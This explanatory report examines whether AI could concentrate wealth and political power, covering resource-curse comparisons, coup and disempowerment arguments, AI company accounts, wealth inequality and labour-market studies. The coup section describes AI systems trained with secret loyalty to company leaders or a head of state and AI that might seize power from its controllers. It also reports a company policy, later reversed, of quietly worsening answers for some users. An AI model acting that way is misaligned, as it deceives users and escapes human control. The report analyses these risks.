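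Researchers disagree about whether oil money leads rulers to neglect ordinary people or to buy them off with generous welfare. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog give an example of each. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, slightly above $8,000, and in both countries one autocrat had ruled since the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think rulers spend on welfare when they fear a revolt.

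*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of token taxes, names Oman among the countries where oil has left most citizens in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The paper recommends passing the taxes now, before governments lose their incentive to do so. That recommendation doesn't depend on Oman, but the example matters for the theory because it shows that a government can rely on oil revenue and still do a great deal for its people.

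Oman's example offers only limited comfort, because if its ruler was generous out of fear of revolt, he could stop being generous once revolt was no longer a threat. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and autonomous drones to make revolts hopeless.

Democracies have coped better with oil. Masi and Ricciuti found in 2019 that most countries became less democratic after discovering it, but that those that were already relatively democratic did not. Norway, the usual example, has an oil fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen. This suggests that strong institutions could also survive an economy based on AI.

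In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar raised the possibility that Norway stayed democratic because its government still needed taxpayers. Oil provides about 30 percent of the Norwegian government's revenue, compared with about 70 percent in the Gulf states and 90 percent in Equatorial Guinea. If that is the reason, Norway is weak evidence about what would happen in a country that got nearly all its revenue from AI.

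A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* commented that Norway and the Congo differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove that good institutions prevented the curse. This objection seems right, and it applies equally to Hadshar's percentages. A better test would be a democracy that drew most of its revenue from a resource for decades. The dependence argument would be weaker if that democracy remained accountable to voters, and stronger if its elections slowly became meaningless.

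AI wealth looks more politically dangerous than oil wealth because it may lack two of oil's limits. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs people in its army and ministries. But oil revenue often goes directly to the state, while AI profits go first to private companies. A government would have to tax those companies, so it might court them rather than repress its citizens.

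### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues treat people as passive. In their paper, *Gradual Disempowerment*, each loss of influence makes the next more likely, and almost nothing counteracts this. Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks this ignores how people have resisted new technology. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, rioters destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers have gone on strike over AI. Many of the people whose jobs are now at risk are skilled professionals, who may organise better than the loom breakers did. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, with the European Union perhaps better placed than the United States to cushion job losses.

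The machine breakers are a weak precedent for success because, as Jedlička acknowledges, their direct impact was often short-lived. The objection is more useful on timing, since workers can strike for as long as employers need them. If AI replaces office workers before it can replace builders and nurses, manual labour might become more valuable for a while. Hadshar sees this as a reason for hope, because people could use the extra leverage to strengthen institutions before they lose it. Kulveit and colleagues are less hopeful, because AI companies would meanwhile be spending their growing profits on influencing policy and public opinion. The outcome then depends on whether voters act before most of the automation has happened, and neither side has much evidence about that.

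### Seizure of power by a small group

The dependence argument describes a slow change that nobody needs to intend. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, are concerned with people who seize power deliberately. Their argument can be put like this:

1. To seize a government today, a leader needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials.
2. Some of them will refuse, delay or warn others, which deters many attempts and defeats others.
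3. AI systems could replace enough of these people.
4. A few people could control those systems.
5. A few people could therefore seize power without wide support.

The group might be a head of state who has military AI trained to obey one person rather than the law. It might also be the leaders of an AI company who secretly build loyalty to themselves into their systems before selling those systems to the government.

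The first premise is true of large and stable countries but has exceptions elsewhere. Hadshar notes that sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967. Small forces can succeed when the rest of the army doesn't intervene, so a group might not need to automate a whole army. Yet coups almost never happen in mature democracies, which is the best evidence for the second premise.

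The interviewer at 80,000 Hours questioned the third premise, pointing out that armies adopt new technology slowly. Hadshar found this worrying, because an army that has bought little AI has little practice in checking it, and fear of a rival could then make it rush. The Manhattan Project, a precedent for such a rush, took only four or five years.

As for the fourth premise, researchers have already trained AI models to pursue hidden objectives, though so far these have been basic and easy to detect. Methods of hiding objectives and methods of detecting them will both improve, and nobody knows whether detection will keep up. Much depends on how far ahead the leading company is, because if its systems are much better than everyone else's, they may be the only ones capable of checking its products.

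The systems might also disobey the people who thought they controlled them. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. AI agents have no sense of loyalty, honour or sacrifice, and they might break the law or act against the regime while the number of redundant and disaffected citizens grows. A reader of *AI-Enabled Coups* made the related point that people who use AI to seize power have to trust it and can't easily use other people to control it, so the AI could take power for itself. Fear of this might deter some plotters. Those it didn't deter could lose power to their own AI, which would leave the rest of the population no better off.

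Even a successful coup might not produce extreme concentration as defined above. No government today makes all the world's important decisions, so a group that seized one government would still have to overcome or outlast the others.

### Dominance without a coup

Hadshar thinks that power could also become concentrated while every election took place on schedule. Pieced together from the article and the interview, the argument is:

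1. AI makes it much easier to turn money into work.
2. A few companies or people have much more money and better AI than everyone else.
3. Their systems supply much of the information and advice that voters, journalists and officials use.
4. Most people live on payments from the state, and they don't notice the loss of political influence or don't mind it.
5. These few companies or people therefore make the decisions that matter.

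A billionaire who wants ten thousand more lawyers today has to find, persuade and organise them, and some will decline the work. With sufficiently capable AI, the billionaire would need only enough chips to run ten thousand copies of a program. This would strengthen an old link between wealth and influence, although how strong that link is today is an empirical question.

Hadshar imagines a future United States in which political parties use AI from large technology companies to help choose candidates, and the AI favours candidates who approve of those companies. The candidates compete over who will pay voters the most. Americans still have the right to vote, but a small group decides foreign policy and what the country invests in.

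In a more extreme version, one country or company outgrows the rest of the world. About half of world output, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour, and a company with a monopoly on AI that could do the same work might capture a large part of that. Suppose a country started with half of world output and grew by 20 percent a year while everyone else grew by 3 percent. Its share would reach 99 percent after about 30 years, or after about seven if its output doubled every year. But throughout that time it would have to stop its technology from spreading and give up some of the gains from trade. Hadshar regards this scenario as speculative.

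The third premise is open to doubt because many people distrust AI, and few would expect a chatbot to be impartial about the company that made it. Hadshar replies that people learned to trust much of what they read on the internet, and that journalists and judges, who will need AI to keep up if events move fast enough, may matter more than the general public. But better AI could equally help everyone check facts.

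A different objection applies to the fourth premise: almost everyone stands to lose, including most of today's rich and powerful, who have the means to fight back. Hadshar answers that many of them could be persuaded to accept the change, because anyone with capital might become far richer, and that they might also mistake it for ordinary lobbying until it was too late. The first answer fits the economic models, in which a higher capital share benefits every large shareholder. The second makes the theory harder to test, because if people can't tell permanent concentration from ordinary lobbying, the presence or absence of lobbying scandals is weak evidence either way.

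### Governments, competitors and open models as checks

Governments can tax AI companies, regulate them or take them over. Hadshar expects at least some redistribution, but doesn't think it would solve the problem, because people who live on state payments have no labour to withhold, as workers do. Kulveit and colleagues add that people would no longer depend on employers, but would depend entirely on the government staying accountable, while the government would have less and less reason to be accountable.

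That is a serious difficulty for cash payments, but less of one for shared ownership if citizens hold assets that a government can't easily take away. Nationalisation would prevent the owners of an AI company from dominating the government, but it would also give officials the systems that a head of state would need to seize power. Hadshar similarly argues that government oversight of AI companies may lower the risk of a takeover by a company but raise the risk of one by the state.

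Competitors are another check. If several companies have similar AI, none can outgrow the rest of the world or be the only one able to inspect its own products. Rival countries can also bring down a regime, as other powers did with Nazi Germany. But competition does little to answer the dependence argument, in which rivalry leads states to replace people with AI. A dozen competing companies could also share an interest in low taxes and weak regulation.

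Open models spread the technology further because anyone can download and run them. They would help a newspaper or a small country that could not afford to train its own, but they don't equalise computing power. If a newspaper can run ten copies of a model and a cloud company can run ten million, the company can still do far more with it. How close open models are to the best closed ones, and who owns the chips, are empirical questions.

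Courts and legislatures can adapt as well, especially if they have good AI of their own. Hadshar thinks they would probably cope if change continued at its present speed, but expects it to speed up. A very rapid acceleration, in which AI improves itself, would make sudden seizures of power and runaway growth more likely, but the arguments that power would concentrate gradually don't depend on it.

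### Evidence that would count against the premises

Most of the premises are empirical, and some can already be measured. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of national output separately from the shares of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of new laws. The results below would weaken particular premises.

| Premise | Argument that relies on it | What would count against it |
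|---|---|---|
| AI makes most human work unnecessary | Dependence | Workers keep a large share of income even as AI becomes far more capable |
| Governments serve people largely because they need them | Dependence | Democracies stay accountable for decades while living mainly off oil or AI |
| A small group can control military AI | Seizure | Systems reliably refuse illegal orders, whoever gives them |
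| Hidden loyalties escape detection | Seizure | Independent auditors consistently find loyalties that others have planted as a test |
| One developer keeps a long lead | Outgrowing the world | Rivals repeatedly catch up within months |
| AI makes it harder for people to see what is happening | Dominance without a coup | People who rely on AI judge political claims more accurately than those who don't |

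None of these results alone would refute all the arguments. If auditors could find every hidden loyalty, for example, a secret takeover would be much harder, but that would do nothing about a government that no longer needed taxpayers. Other premises depend partly on values. Hadshar and someone who cares only about living standards could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether a rich population with no political influence has lost something important.

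### The argument that concentration is safer

Some people accept that AI may concentrate power but think the alternative could be worse. Hadshar sets out their case without endorsing it. If anyone can use the most capable AI, someone may use it to make a biological weapon. Competing companies have a reason to skimp on safety, while a single developer could take its time. And if one country held all the power, there would be no wars between great powers.

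Hadshar doubts that the choice is so stark, since regulation, international agreements and better technical safeguards could also reduce these dangers. A race to become the sole developer might increase them, because each competitor would have more to lose by coming second. The argument also depends on the winner being careful. A single developer would have fewer reasons to hurry but nobody to correct its mistakes.

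In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski takes the danger of AI-assisted weapons seriously but rejects secrecy as the answer. Konwinski argues that aviation and medicine became safer because many people could find errors and challenge assumptions. As an example of what can go wrong, Konwinski cites an Anthropic policy that could quietly worsen the answers its AI gave to users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers protested. Konwinski objected mainly to the company's assumption that the decision was its own to make.

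Konwinski proposes a public research commons with access to the best models and large amounts of compute. It would let more scientists look for flaws without requiring anyone to give dangerous capabilities to the general public, although it wouldn't match the budgets of the largest companies. Hadshar likewise suggests sharing the best systems widely when that is safe, and otherwise with several trusted institutions, such as legislatures and independent auditors. The case for concentration is strongest when the alternative is unrestricted release of a model that could help make weapons, and much weaker when the alternative is letting a few hundred outside researchers examine that model under supervision.

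## Company accounts and ownership data: who earns from AI now

The economic and political arguments both start from the premise that some owners earn a great deal from AI. By autumn 2026 some did, but most of the new fortunes came from rising share prices rather than profits from selling AI. Nvidia, which designs AI chips, was making enormous profits. The two leading model developers were not, yet investors valued each at more than a trillion dollars.

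Customers such as law firms pay Anthropic to use its AI model, Claude. Anthropic pays a cloud company for compute, and the cloud company buys chips from Nvidia. Investors also put money into companies along this chain, so Nvidia can profit even if customers pay less than the total cost of providing the service.

### Chips and clouds

Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, 103 percent more than a year earlier. Its net income was $65.3 billion, or 56 percent of revenue, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Data centres brought in about 93 percent of the revenue. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to its shareholders that quarter through dividends and share buybacks.

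Some of this profit is very probably rent. Nvidia's products sell for about four times what they cost to make, a price that would normally attract competitors willing to charge three times the cost. But part of the profit is the return on a bet Nvidia made on AI before there was much demand, and company accounts don't separate that return from rent.

The pattern partly fits Growiec and colleagues' prediction that income will go to the owners of scarce hardware. However, Nvidia leaves the manufacturing to other companies and mainly owns chip designs. These designs are information, like software, and they earn money because competitors can't legally copy them and haven't matched them.

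Nvidia's largest customers are the hyperscalers, a few giant cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They bought $60.1 billion of the $107.6 billion in data-centre products that Nvidia sold in the third quarter of its 2027 fiscal year, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's filing. It is harder to see how much the hyperscalers earn from AI, because they also sell advertising, office software and groceries.

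Google supplies Anthropic with computing, sells its products and competes with it. Anthropic has committed to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud, according to Rijo's (2026) report on its filing, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the online marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*.

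### Whether model developers are profitable

OpenAI's losses exceed its revenue. Anthropic is close to breaking even. It made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss in the third.

The table gives their results in billions of dollars. An operating result is revenue minus the costs of running the business. The adjusted version leaves out pay in shares and, for Anthropic, charitable contributions.

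| | Anthropic, April–June | Anthropic, July–September | OpenAI, April–June | OpenAI, July–September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 11.6 | 17.0 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| Adjusted operating result | +2.2 | +2.5 | −10.1 | −10.9 |
| Adjusted result per dollar of revenue | +$0.19 | +$0.15 | −$1.50 | −$1.09 |
| Operating result including those costs | +1.0 | −0.6 | – | −13.5 |

Anthropic's figures come from the filing for its share listing, and its quarterly accounts are unaudited. OpenAI publishes no accounts, so its figures come from investor documents that journalists saw, which Dina (2026) summarises in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. The last figure adds $2.6 billion of pay in shares, an amount taken from 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese article relaying the Wall Street Journal's reporting. The revenue gap is probably smaller than it looks,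 because Anthropic counts the full value of sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales.

Anthropic made a loss in the third quarter because of two large expenses. It spent $5.0 billion on compute bought at short notice, which costs much more than compute bought under multi-year contracts. It also recorded a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches its employees' donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion, even after counting share-based pay as a cost. Share-based pay should count as a cost because it gives employees part of the company.

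The filing also reports a far bigger net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose a lender can exchange a $100 loan for shares that were worth $100 when the loan was made. If the shares triple in value, the company owes something worth $300 and records a $200 loss, although no money has left its account. Most of Anthropic's net loss therefore came from the rise in its own value, which makes the loss a poor measure of how the business performed. In the same six months, its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used.

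OpenAI's adjusted costs were about $20.9 billion in the third quarter, more than twice its revenue, so investors and lenders in effect covered more than half of them. Part of that money goes to cloud companies and then to Nvidia. Chip profits therefore depend on investors' expectations as well as on what customers pay for AI.

Investors expect AI companies' profits to grow substantially. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in November and had put off its own listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Anthropic listed at about $1.5 trillion. For an investor buying at that price to get a return of 7 percent a year, Anthropic would eventually have to earn roughly $100 billion a year. Its annualized adjusted profit in the third quarter was $10 billion.

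AI companies often quote annualised revenue, which needs particular care because it is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier.

### Companies that use AI

The chain starts with the companies that buy AI. More than 11,900 customers each generated at least $100,000 in revenue for Anthropic in the year to September, and about 250 of them generated more than $10 million each. The five largest accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of around $1.7 billion each.

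These figures record what customers paid, but not what they gained. Suppose a bank pays $10 million for AI and saves $30 million on processing loans. The $20 million difference appears in its accounts as ordinary profit, not identified as coming from AI. If rival banks make the same saving and compete for borrowers, the gain goes to the borrowers as cheaper loans and appears in nobody's profits. Company accounts therefore understate how widely the benefits of AI have spread and are a poor guide to how much of the benefit AI users keep.

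### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering in November 2026, the largest ever, selling shares at $83 each. The shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November at $111.50 and rose as high as $114.99, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that they closed at just over $97, 17 percent above the offer price. By the end of the next day they had fallen to about $89, a fifth below the first day's opening price.

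Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders holds about 240 million shares, according to *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the offer price, each stake is worth about $20 billion. The investment firm Hill estimated that other employees had an average of more than $44 million and that 598 of them had at least $100 million, according to *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A* (Fore, 2026).

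Anthropic's founders and employees own a minority of the company. *AI people are very, very, very, very rich* (Smith, 2026) quotes a breakdown that gives the co-founders about 10 percent, other employees 17 percent and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund 5 percent. Outside investors presumably own most of the remaining two thirds. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that small investors could get up to 20 percent of the shares on offer. But the whole offering was only around 5 percent of the company, so small investors received at most about 1 percent of it.

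According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company that the co-founders control has 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, five times their share of the wealth. However, the co-founders cannot choose most of the board, because a trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic elects a majority of the directors. Measuring the founders' power therefore requires looking at these voting arrangements as well as the value of their shares.

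### The comparison with 45 million families

On Anthropic's first day of trading, Steven Rattner, who had led President Obama's task force on the car industry, posted a chart comparing two sums. Anthropic's founders and employees, about 5,300 people, held stakes worth $433 billion at that day's closing price. The poorest third of American households, about 45 million families, had a combined wealth of $432 billion. *Fourteen to One* (Herbst 2026) gives both figures and notes that the households' total was larger the next day.

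The first bar is consistent with the filing. Seven stakes of 240 million shares at $97.17 come to $163 billion, the figure the chart shows for the founders. That leaves $270 billion for everyone else, or about $51 million each. The comparison was therefore right that evening, but it would have been wrong at any price below about $97. At the offer price, the stakes would have been worth about $370 billion.

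Changes in the share price do not fully explain why estimates for later days differ. Fore puts the stakes at closer to $350 billion once the price was around $88, but the shares in Rattner's chart would have been worth about $392 billion at that price, probably because the two estimates count different shares. Estimates of the whole company's value also differ. Smith gives $1.175 trillion for the day after the listing, but the share count behind the $2 trillion figure would give over $1.5 trillion for that day. Such gaps can arise because some estimates include shares that employees have yet to receive.

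Even with an agreed count, a stake is worth its market price only if the owner can sell at that price. The price came from trading in a small part of the company, and it would fall if all 5,300 people tried to sell at once. Employees usually have to wait months after a listing before they can sell at all, and they will also owe tax. The founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, which would leave them with about $33 billion of the $163 billion. However, donors often keep some influence over how charities spend such gifts.

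The second bar also has a problem, because many families owe more than they own and their debts cancel out other families' savings. Cooke (2026), in *Why Anthropic's '45 Million Families' Wealth Stat Misleads*, points out that anyone whose debts don't exceed their assets could therefore be called richer than many families combined. By this method Senator Bernie Sanders, with perhaps $1 million to $3 million, is richer than 38 million families combined. If the two comparisons use similar data, nearly all of the $432 billion belongs to the seven million families between Cooke's 38 million and Rattner's 45 million. The poorest third also includes people such as a young surgeon with student loans, who has no wealth but good prospects.

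$433 billion is a great deal of money, so Cooke goes too far in calling the statistic meaningless. A fairer measure is the share of US household wealth, which totaled about $186 trillion in mid-2026. At Thursday's price, Anthropic's founders and employees held 0.23 percent of that total, which is a very small part but about sixty times their share of US households.

### How unequally Americans own wealth and shares

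The Federal Reserve has estimated the distribution of wealth in the same way since 1989. Herbst reports these figures from it:

| Share of US household wealth | 1989 | End of 2024 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 1 percent | 22.8% | 30.9% | 32.5% |
| Poorest half | 3.5% | 2.4% | 2.3% |

In the latest figures, the richest 1 percent hold a larger share of wealth than at any time since the series began. They own $60.3 trillion, about 14 times as much as the poorest half. Barr notes that the richest 0.1 percent alone hold 15 percent of all wealth. The figures end in June, so they don't include Anthropic's listing.

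Most of the increase came before 2025, so AI cannot be the main cause of the long trend. The share of the richest 1 percent has risen faster since then, by 1.6 percentage points in 18 months, while investors were bidding up AI companies. The timing suggests that AI may have contributed, but the series doesn't separate AI stocks from other stocks, and 18 months is too short to tell a new trend from an ordinary stock-market boom.

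Shares are distributed more unequally than US wealth as a whole, with a Gini coefficient above 0.9 compared with 0.75. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, according to Trammell. The United States is more unequal than other developed countries, but not an outlier. Trammell, drawing on Piketty, notes that wealth has been much more concentrated than income in every country and period on record. A rise in the capital share would therefore leave many households in other countries with little to live on too.

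Private companies narrow ownership further. They held 8 percent of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent today. Trammell attributes the increase mainly to the growing value of secret technology. Outsiders find it hard to judge what an unpublished method is worth, so small investors offer less for a company that relies on one than large investors who can inspect it. Anthropic, for example, began in 2021 and was already worth more than a trillion dollars by the time the public could buy its shares directly.

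Even before that, ordinary shareholders could hold indirect stakes in private companies, because large listed companies own parts of them. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, for example, so anyone whose pension fund held Microsoft shares had a small stake in OpenAI. Americans who owned no shares at all had no such stake.

### How few companies sell models and own compute

Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter. Other companies also sell models, but exact market shares are hard to work out because Google and Meta do so within much larger businesses.

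Barr cites a 2025 paper by Korinek and Vipra that gives reasons to expect the market to stay concentrated. More data and compute make better models, which favours companies that are already large. AI also helps develop the next AI, so a company with a lead may be able to extend it. Anthropic's filing gives some support to the second point. In a passage that Rijo quotes, the company writes that it may soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". But a rival whose AI is nearly as good gets nearly the same help, so the effect leads to monopoly only if the gap is large or grows.

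Ownership of compute is concentrated, though less so than a year ago. Hyperscalers bought 56 percent of Nvidia's data-centre products in the latest quarter. Nvidia's other data-centre customers, which include smaller cloud companies, industrial firms and governments, bought almost three times as much as a year earlier. The two groups' growth rates imply that the hyperscalers' share was close to 69 percent a year ago. Wider ownership of chips does not necessarily give more developers access to them, because a smaller cloud company can rent all of its chips to Anthropic or OpenAI.

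Developers are also reserving compute far in advance. Anthropic has signed commitments of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure over the next two decades. That equals 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. A new competitor would struggle to find as much capacity or credit. The contracts would become a heavy burden if Anthropic's sales stopped growing, because it would still owe much of the money.

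### Whether the profits will last

Prices are already falling. Discounts and price cuts on new models reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). That is only 3 or 4 percent of its sales, and greater use added many times that amount. OpenAI cut prices more steeply. The Straits Times calls the cuts aggressive and lists them among the reasons OpenAI's sales recovered.

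Open models, which are free to download, also limit what developers can charge for closed ones. The best open models are only months behind the leading closed models. If an open model can sort an insurer's claims well enough, the insurer won't pay much more for a closed model than it would cost to run the open one. A developer can then charge high prices only for work that last year's models couldn't do, and has to keep paying for research to stay ahead. Low model prices don't reduce the profits on chips, however, because open models need compute too.

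The lead in sales has changed hands quickly. In the third quarter of 2025 OpenAI took in roughly two and a half times as much as Anthropic. Anthropic overtook it in the second quarter of 2026 and took in 1.7 times as much in the third. By then OpenAI was growing slightly faster again, while Anthropic's quarterly growth had dropped from 144 percent to 47 percent. So far no company has held the secure lead that the theories of political dominance assume. But the same two companies have held the top two places throughout, and two competing firms can both make large profits.

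Investors may have overpaid for AI investments, and people who own no AI shares bear some of the risk. According to a November 2026 Federal Reserve report quoted by Herbst, the largest US banks have "close to $1 trillion of exposure" to technology companies, data-centre developers, utilities and related borrowers. If AI companies earned less than investors expect, the richest 1 percent's share of wealth would probably fall. The losses could also make banks less willing to lend to families and firms that had gained nothing from the boom.

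## Labour-market studies: pay and jobs so far

Workers could lose income to AI whether or not the companies that make it are profitable. Researchers have looked for such losses in payrolls, tax records, regional statistics and national accounts. By late 2026 the clearest sign of them was a shortage of jobs for people in their early twenties in occupations where AI can do much of the work. Economists disagreed about how much of that shortage AI had caused.

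### How researchers rank jobs by exposure

Employers seldom record that they decided not to hire someone because of AI, so most studies compare occupations by their **exposure**, an estimate of how much of the work AI could do or already does. A widely used ranking by Eloundou and colleagues (2024) starts from a list of the tasks in each US occupation. The AI model GPT-4 rates how far a language model could take over each task, and the ratings add up to the occupation's score.

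Anthropic publishes a different measure, based on what people ask its model Claude to do. Claude also sorts the requests into automation, such as writing a support worker's reply to an angry customer, and complementary use, such as commenting on the worker's own draft. The measure covers only Claude, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in how useful its product appears.

Neither measure shows whether a particular employer has adopted AI. More exposed jobs also tend to have more educated workers. In the least exposed fifth of Eloundou's ranking, no occupation has more than 35 percent college graduates. Comparing the most and least exposed jobs therefore partly means comparing more and less educated workers, such as accountants and roofers, and anything else that hurts accountants but not roofers can look like an effect of AI.

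### Young workers in US payroll records

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at the same set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. There was no sign of widespread job losses at these firms after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Overall employment grew by about 6 percent, and employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew by 4 percent.

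Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment has fallen by about 11 percent since 2022 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and risen by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the rest. This shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

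Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms fell by only about 2 percent. The 19 percent is not the share of young people who lost work, because a graduate who becomes a care worker instead of a junior programmer lowers one of the two numbers being compared and raises the other.

Few young workers in exposed jobs were dismissed. They left or lost their positions less often than before 2022, but firms hired fewer newcomers. Base salaries hardly diverged, although the records omit bonuses and company shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs.

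The main weakness is that ADP's clients are larger than the average US firm and employ more people in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 percentage points in the ADP data but 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The margin of error for the survey estimate included zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They differ most on education, health and public administration. ADP also supports the Stanford laboratory that produced the study and may review the paper to protect confidential information.

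Government records support the direction of the finding. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, compares industries within states. In the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because the workforce was smaller. For example, 16 hires for 80 workers is the same rate as 20 for 100. Comparing industries is cruder than comparing occupations because it treats a bank's guards as equally exposed as its analysts.

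Atkinson and Yamco (2026), researchers at the Dallas Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, used the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of households. *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* found that employment fell somewhat more in AI-exposed occupations, but only among younger workers, and that this had barely affected overall unemployment. The survey reaches few young people in any one occupation, so its estimates are noisy.

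Anthropic also published a paper on the question, by Massenkoff and McCrory, in March 2026. Barr cited it when saying that AI may have made it harder for young people to enter some jobs. Anthropic's interests could bias the findings in either direction, because large effects on employment make its product look capable but also invite taxes and regulation. The Census Bureau's similar result is more reassuring than a second company study would be, because the bureau doesn't sell AI.

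### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) call the AI explanation flawed. The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and firms tend to hire less when borrowing is expensive. Others blame remote work, which makes it harder to train beginners, or disrupted schooling during the pandemic.

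Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in the relevant respect. The table shows how much more slowly employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, from November 2022 to June 2026. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals, calculated from the standard errors in the paper.

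| Adjusted for | Gap in percentage points | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of college graduates | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates make almost no difference here, because the occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, are mostly not exposed to AI. However, the sensitivity measure predates 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office work. Using a different method, Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the decline in young workers' employment to interest rates.

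Education matters much more. Adjusting for it halves the gap, and with all three adjustments the gap might be zero. But adjusting for education may remove part of the effect that the researchers want to measure, because AI may replace graduates by doing what they learned at college. If the pandemic damaged graduates' prospects for reasons unrelated to AI, the smaller figure is closer to the truth.

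Over-hiring also explains part of the decline. Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, and by mid-2020 young workers' employment in them had risen about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed jobs. It has since fallen about 30 points on the same measure. The first 13 points of that fall, complete by November 2022, reversed the earlier gain. The other 17 came later and the decline has continued, whereas a correction for over-hiring should have ended once the gain was reversed.

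The timing of the decline fits AI less well once researchers adjust for how individual firms are doing. In a February note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) accept that the decline becomes significant only in 2024 after this adjustment, and that other factors probably explain at least part of the earlier fall.

Two patterns still suggest that AI is part of the cause. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks, but not in those where they mainly use it as an aid. It also fell most in the states where people use Claude most, by about 19 percent in the most exposed jobs. Neither pattern is proof. The states, for example, may differ in other ways, such as how many technology firms they have. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* concludes that exposure to AI does not appear to be driving the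 weak market for young graduates. It notes that young graduates were more likely to hold jobs that don't require a degree as late as 2017 than they are today. AI probably explains some of the missing entry-level jobs, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how many.

### Danish workers who use chatbots

A more direct approach is to compare people who use AI with people who don't. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers came from 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists, teachers and software developers. Statistics Denmark linked their answers to official records of their pay and hours up to December 2024.

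The comparison is a difference-in-differences. If pay rose by 6 percent after ChatGPT's release for both chatbot users and similar non-users, the estimated effect is zero, even if the users earned more all along. Humlum and Vestergaard found average effects close to zero on both pay and hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. The result was the same for daily users, and none of the 11 occupations showed a significant effect.

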